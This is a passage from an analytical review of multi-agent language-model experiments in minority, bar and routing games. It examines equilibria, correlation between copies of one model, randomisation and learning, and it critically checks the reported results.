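If two of the four agents always make a request and the other two never do, the resource is never overloaded, but the excluded pair loses every round. Neither excluded agent can gain by making a request, because that would cause an overload. Three regular users and one abstainer also form a pure equilibrium. The three lose every round, but any one of them who stopped making requests would still lose, because abstainers lose whenever the resource has room. A group could therefore settle into fixed choices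 and still overload the resource every round. Two pairs taking turns would avoid overload without excluding anyone, but the agents would need some way of agreeing on the pairs.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike. If each agent requests with probability $p$ and every pair of agents has correlation $\rho$, the variance of total demand is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

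If four agents each flip a separate coin to decide whether to use a resource, the number who use it has a variance of 1. If they all follow the same coin, the variance is 4 and they overload the resource half the time.

Correlation alone cannot explain the result for the larger models. If four agents make two requests per round on average, they can make three or more in at most two thirds of rounds. These agents caused overloads in 72.5% of rounds, so they must also have requested too often. Correlation alone cannot explain the overloads in groups with a shared personality either, because the correlations between agents were small, typically below about 0.15. Three independent agents who each made a request in 80% of rounds would cause about as many overloads as the optimists did.

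The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson warn that the number of agents, capacity, personalities, model size and method of adding randomness all varied across the 43 runs. They report no confidence intervals for the headline figures. In some runs, the software reversed each agent's decision with 15% probability. These reversals would cause an overload in about 21% of rounds even if two agents always tried to request and two always tried to stay out.

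The overload rate of 72.5% is hard to reconcile with Mori and Johnson's clustering of agents. Every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a cluster whose members took part in overloads in only 20.6% of rounds on average. The two figures may come from different runs.

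### When a better model stops paying

In the minority game, an odd number of players each choose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) use this game in *Crowded at the Frontier* to study how much a stronger language model is worth once many competitors have it too.

Suppose that in some round the agents using a weaker model lean towards A, each picking it with probability $\tfrac12+e$. Agents using the stronger model detect this and pick B with probability $q$. If a vote for A counts as $+1$ and a vote for B as $-1$, the average vote is $2e$ for the weaker model and $-(2q-1)$ for the stronger one. When a share $f$ of the agents use the stronger model, the average vote of the whole group is

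$$2e(1-f)-(2q-1)f.$$

As long as this is positive, B is the less crowded side and the stronger model has the advantage. It reaches zero at

$$f^*=\frac{2e}{2e+2q-1}.$$

With $e=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, the threshold is $0.2/0.8=0.25$. At that threshold, a group of 100 has 75 weaker agents, who contribute 15 net votes for A, and 25 stronger agents, who cancel them with 15 net votes for B. The threshold is lower when the stronger model is more reliable, and falls to about 0.17 at $q=1$.

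Above the threshold, stronger agents that keep following the same rule end up on the crowded side and lose. In a very large group with these values, their payoff advantage per round over the weaker agents drops abruptly from $+0.8$ to $-0.8$. If they could divide themselves between the sides so that B stayed just below half, they would keep an advantage of $2e/f$, or 0.4 when half the agents use the stronger model.

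Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw its total score and, for the previous three rounds, the winning sides, its own choices and its payoffs. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and they analysed the last 50. They estimated $e$ from a group with only the smaller model and $q$ from a group with a single Pro agent.

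| Pro agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Predicted if they follow one rule | Predicted if they divide themselves well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements are close to the predictions for agents that follow one rule. The estimates $e = 0.039$ and $q = 0.737$ give a threshold of 0.14, and the measured advantage vanished at a share of about 0.13. Each setting had only one to three runs, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In simulations of the same size, the predicted threshold ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The single Pro agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.13.

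It is also unclear whether Pro detects which side the crowd favours. Six of 11 agents are a majority, so if they all followed the same rule, they would lose to the others whichever side they chose. Pro agents chose against the side the crowd favoured in 54% of cases, barely more than chance.

Eleven agents flipping fair coins would each lose about 0.25 per round on average, since fewer than half can win. Eleven Flash-Lite agents lost about the same, 0.26, while 11 Pro agents lost 0.40. With a steady split of five against six, the average loss would be only 0.09 per agent.

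### What private random numbers changed

Chong and colleagues then added a private random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, which the agent could use or ignore. Copies could use it to act differently from one another, for example by choosing A whenever the number was below one half.

The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three. The advantage did not return, and with a single Pro agent it fell from +0.11 to −0.04. With six, the loss shrank from 0.33 to 0.24, but the 0.24 comes from a single run.

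The models' choices seem to have rarely followed the number. It appeared in 88% of Flash-Lite's explanations, but Flash-Lite's choices matched the simple rule above in only 52% of cases and Pro's in 58%, compared with 50% by chance. Mori and Johnson recommend using language models to set the probabilities and a random process to make the draw, which would avoid this problem.

How much an agent should randomise also depends on how many others use the same model. In the calculation with $e=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, when half the agents use the stronger model, each must replace more than two thirds of its choices with coin flips to keep an advantage. When 90% use it, each must replace about 96%, so the model's judgement hardly matters. The only agent using the stronger model should not randomise at all, but agents usually cannot tell how many others have the same model.

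### Larger groups and more information

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, play a bar game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 for going to the bar if at most six agents went, −2 for going if more went, and 1 for staying home. In the game's strict pure equilibria, the same six agents always go and the group earns 64 per round. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent expects 1 whether it goes or stays home, so the group averages only 10 per round.

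The copies did little better than that. When agents saw only the previous round's total attendance and their own history, the group earned about 15 per round, after adjusting for the discount that Ilami and Heydari apply to later rounds. When every agent also saw the past choices of all the others, the group earned about 10, as much as if everyone had always stayed home. If each agent had gone with probability 0.4, the group would have averaged about 41.

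Ilami and Heydari describe attendance as "flapping" between too many and too few. They found that agents tended to avoid the choices they had just seen other agents make, so more information made the group's swings more coordinated. In the entry game, by contrast, the groups of people who could see exactly who had entered sorted themselves best. The result for the copies comes from a single small model, whose prompt described going to the bar as usually the better choice.

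In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let twenty copies of GPT-4o move around a grid with a bar in the middle and send messages to agents nearby. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance tended to settle slightly above that level. Agents inside stayed put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded.

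The agents divided into roles to some extent. A few stayed outside to the end, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make room for others. Agents who stayed when the bar first became crowded had usually been inside longer than those who left. The bar remained too crowded for comfort. The prompt set no goal or payoffs, so it is impossible to tell whether any agent would have gained by moving.

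### Whether the agents settle

If a group in Chong and colleagues' minority game settled, it would split five against six in every round, and the variance of its net vote, divided by the number of agents, would be at most 0.09. In rounds 51 to 100, this figure was between 0.67 and 2.59 across all their settings, compared with 1 for independent coin flips, so none of the groups had settled. The copies of Qwen did not reach a steady division either, although one would have earned them large rewards. Individual agents in Mori and Johnson's study sometimes stuck to one choice. Three never obtained the resource in 100 rounds, and three others requested it in every round without success because it was always overloaded.

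The clearest case of agents settling on their choices comes from a traffic simulation in *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025), where 40 agents chose routes on 20 simulated days. They all took the same road on the first day, then split between the roads and kept to their routes. But the agents had instructions to behave like people who are reluctant to change their habits, so part of this stability came from the prompts.

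*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents dividing network resources tended to cooperate instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds, and that the results depend on the prompt and the model. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes stable outcomes as difficult to reach for agents that rely on prompts alone, especially when the equilibrium requires randomising.

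Simpler learners do settle in games of this kind. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers players who use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each choice. Under suitable settings, most players develop a fixed preference while one "pathetic individual" keeps switching, which benefits everyone else. The minority game has an equilibrium of this form, in which five of the 11 players stay on each side. The last player loses whichever side it picks, so it has no reason to stop switching, like the third player on two equal links.

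### Whether prompted agents learn

The convergence theorems for multiplicative weights and similar rules describe players who carry their choice probabilities from round to round and adjust them slightly after each new cost. Michou and colleagues point out that even when players know the cost of every choice, convergence to a pure equilibrium depends on the update rule. A prompted language model has no explicit update rule. Its parameters stay the same throughout the game, and only the history in its prompt changes.

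If the prompt contains only the last few rounds, the model's preferences cannot keep growing stronger as evidence accumulates. Two copies with the same recent history and the same score will behave alike, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The theorems, including their guarantees that regret per round shrinks to zero, therefore do not apply.

An agent can settle without learning in this sense, though. Suppose two copies on the equal links each repeat their choice after having a link to themselves and pick a link at random after a collision. They separate after two rounds on average and never collide again. This rule needs a memory of only one round, and it works because the copies' own histories differ once they have made different choices. Experiments would be needed to tell whether language models follow such a rule.

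The way a prompt presents past rounds affects what agents choose. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had identical agents choose repeatedly between routes and varied three features of the prompt. Agents changed routes less often and came closer to equilibrium when they received a summary of past rounds instead of the full transcript. Showing them their regret instead of their payoffs also helped, as did leaving out the other agents' choices. Regret is how much better the best choice would have been in that round, so it gives an agent some information about the routes it did not take. The last result fits Ilami and Heydari's finding that copies did worse in the bar game when they saw more of the other agents' choices.

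Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it is closer to the learning the theorems describe. But it often trains copies of the same model together. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the usual method for two-player games, in which one set of parameters plays both sides and the prompt specifies which side the model is playing.

If the prompts did not distinguish two copies of a model choosing between equal links A and B, training could only adjust the one probability of choosing A that both copies share. At best, the model would learn to choose each link with probability 1/2, and the copies would still collide half the time. If the prompts do state which player each copy is, the same training could teach the model that the first player takes A and the second takes B.
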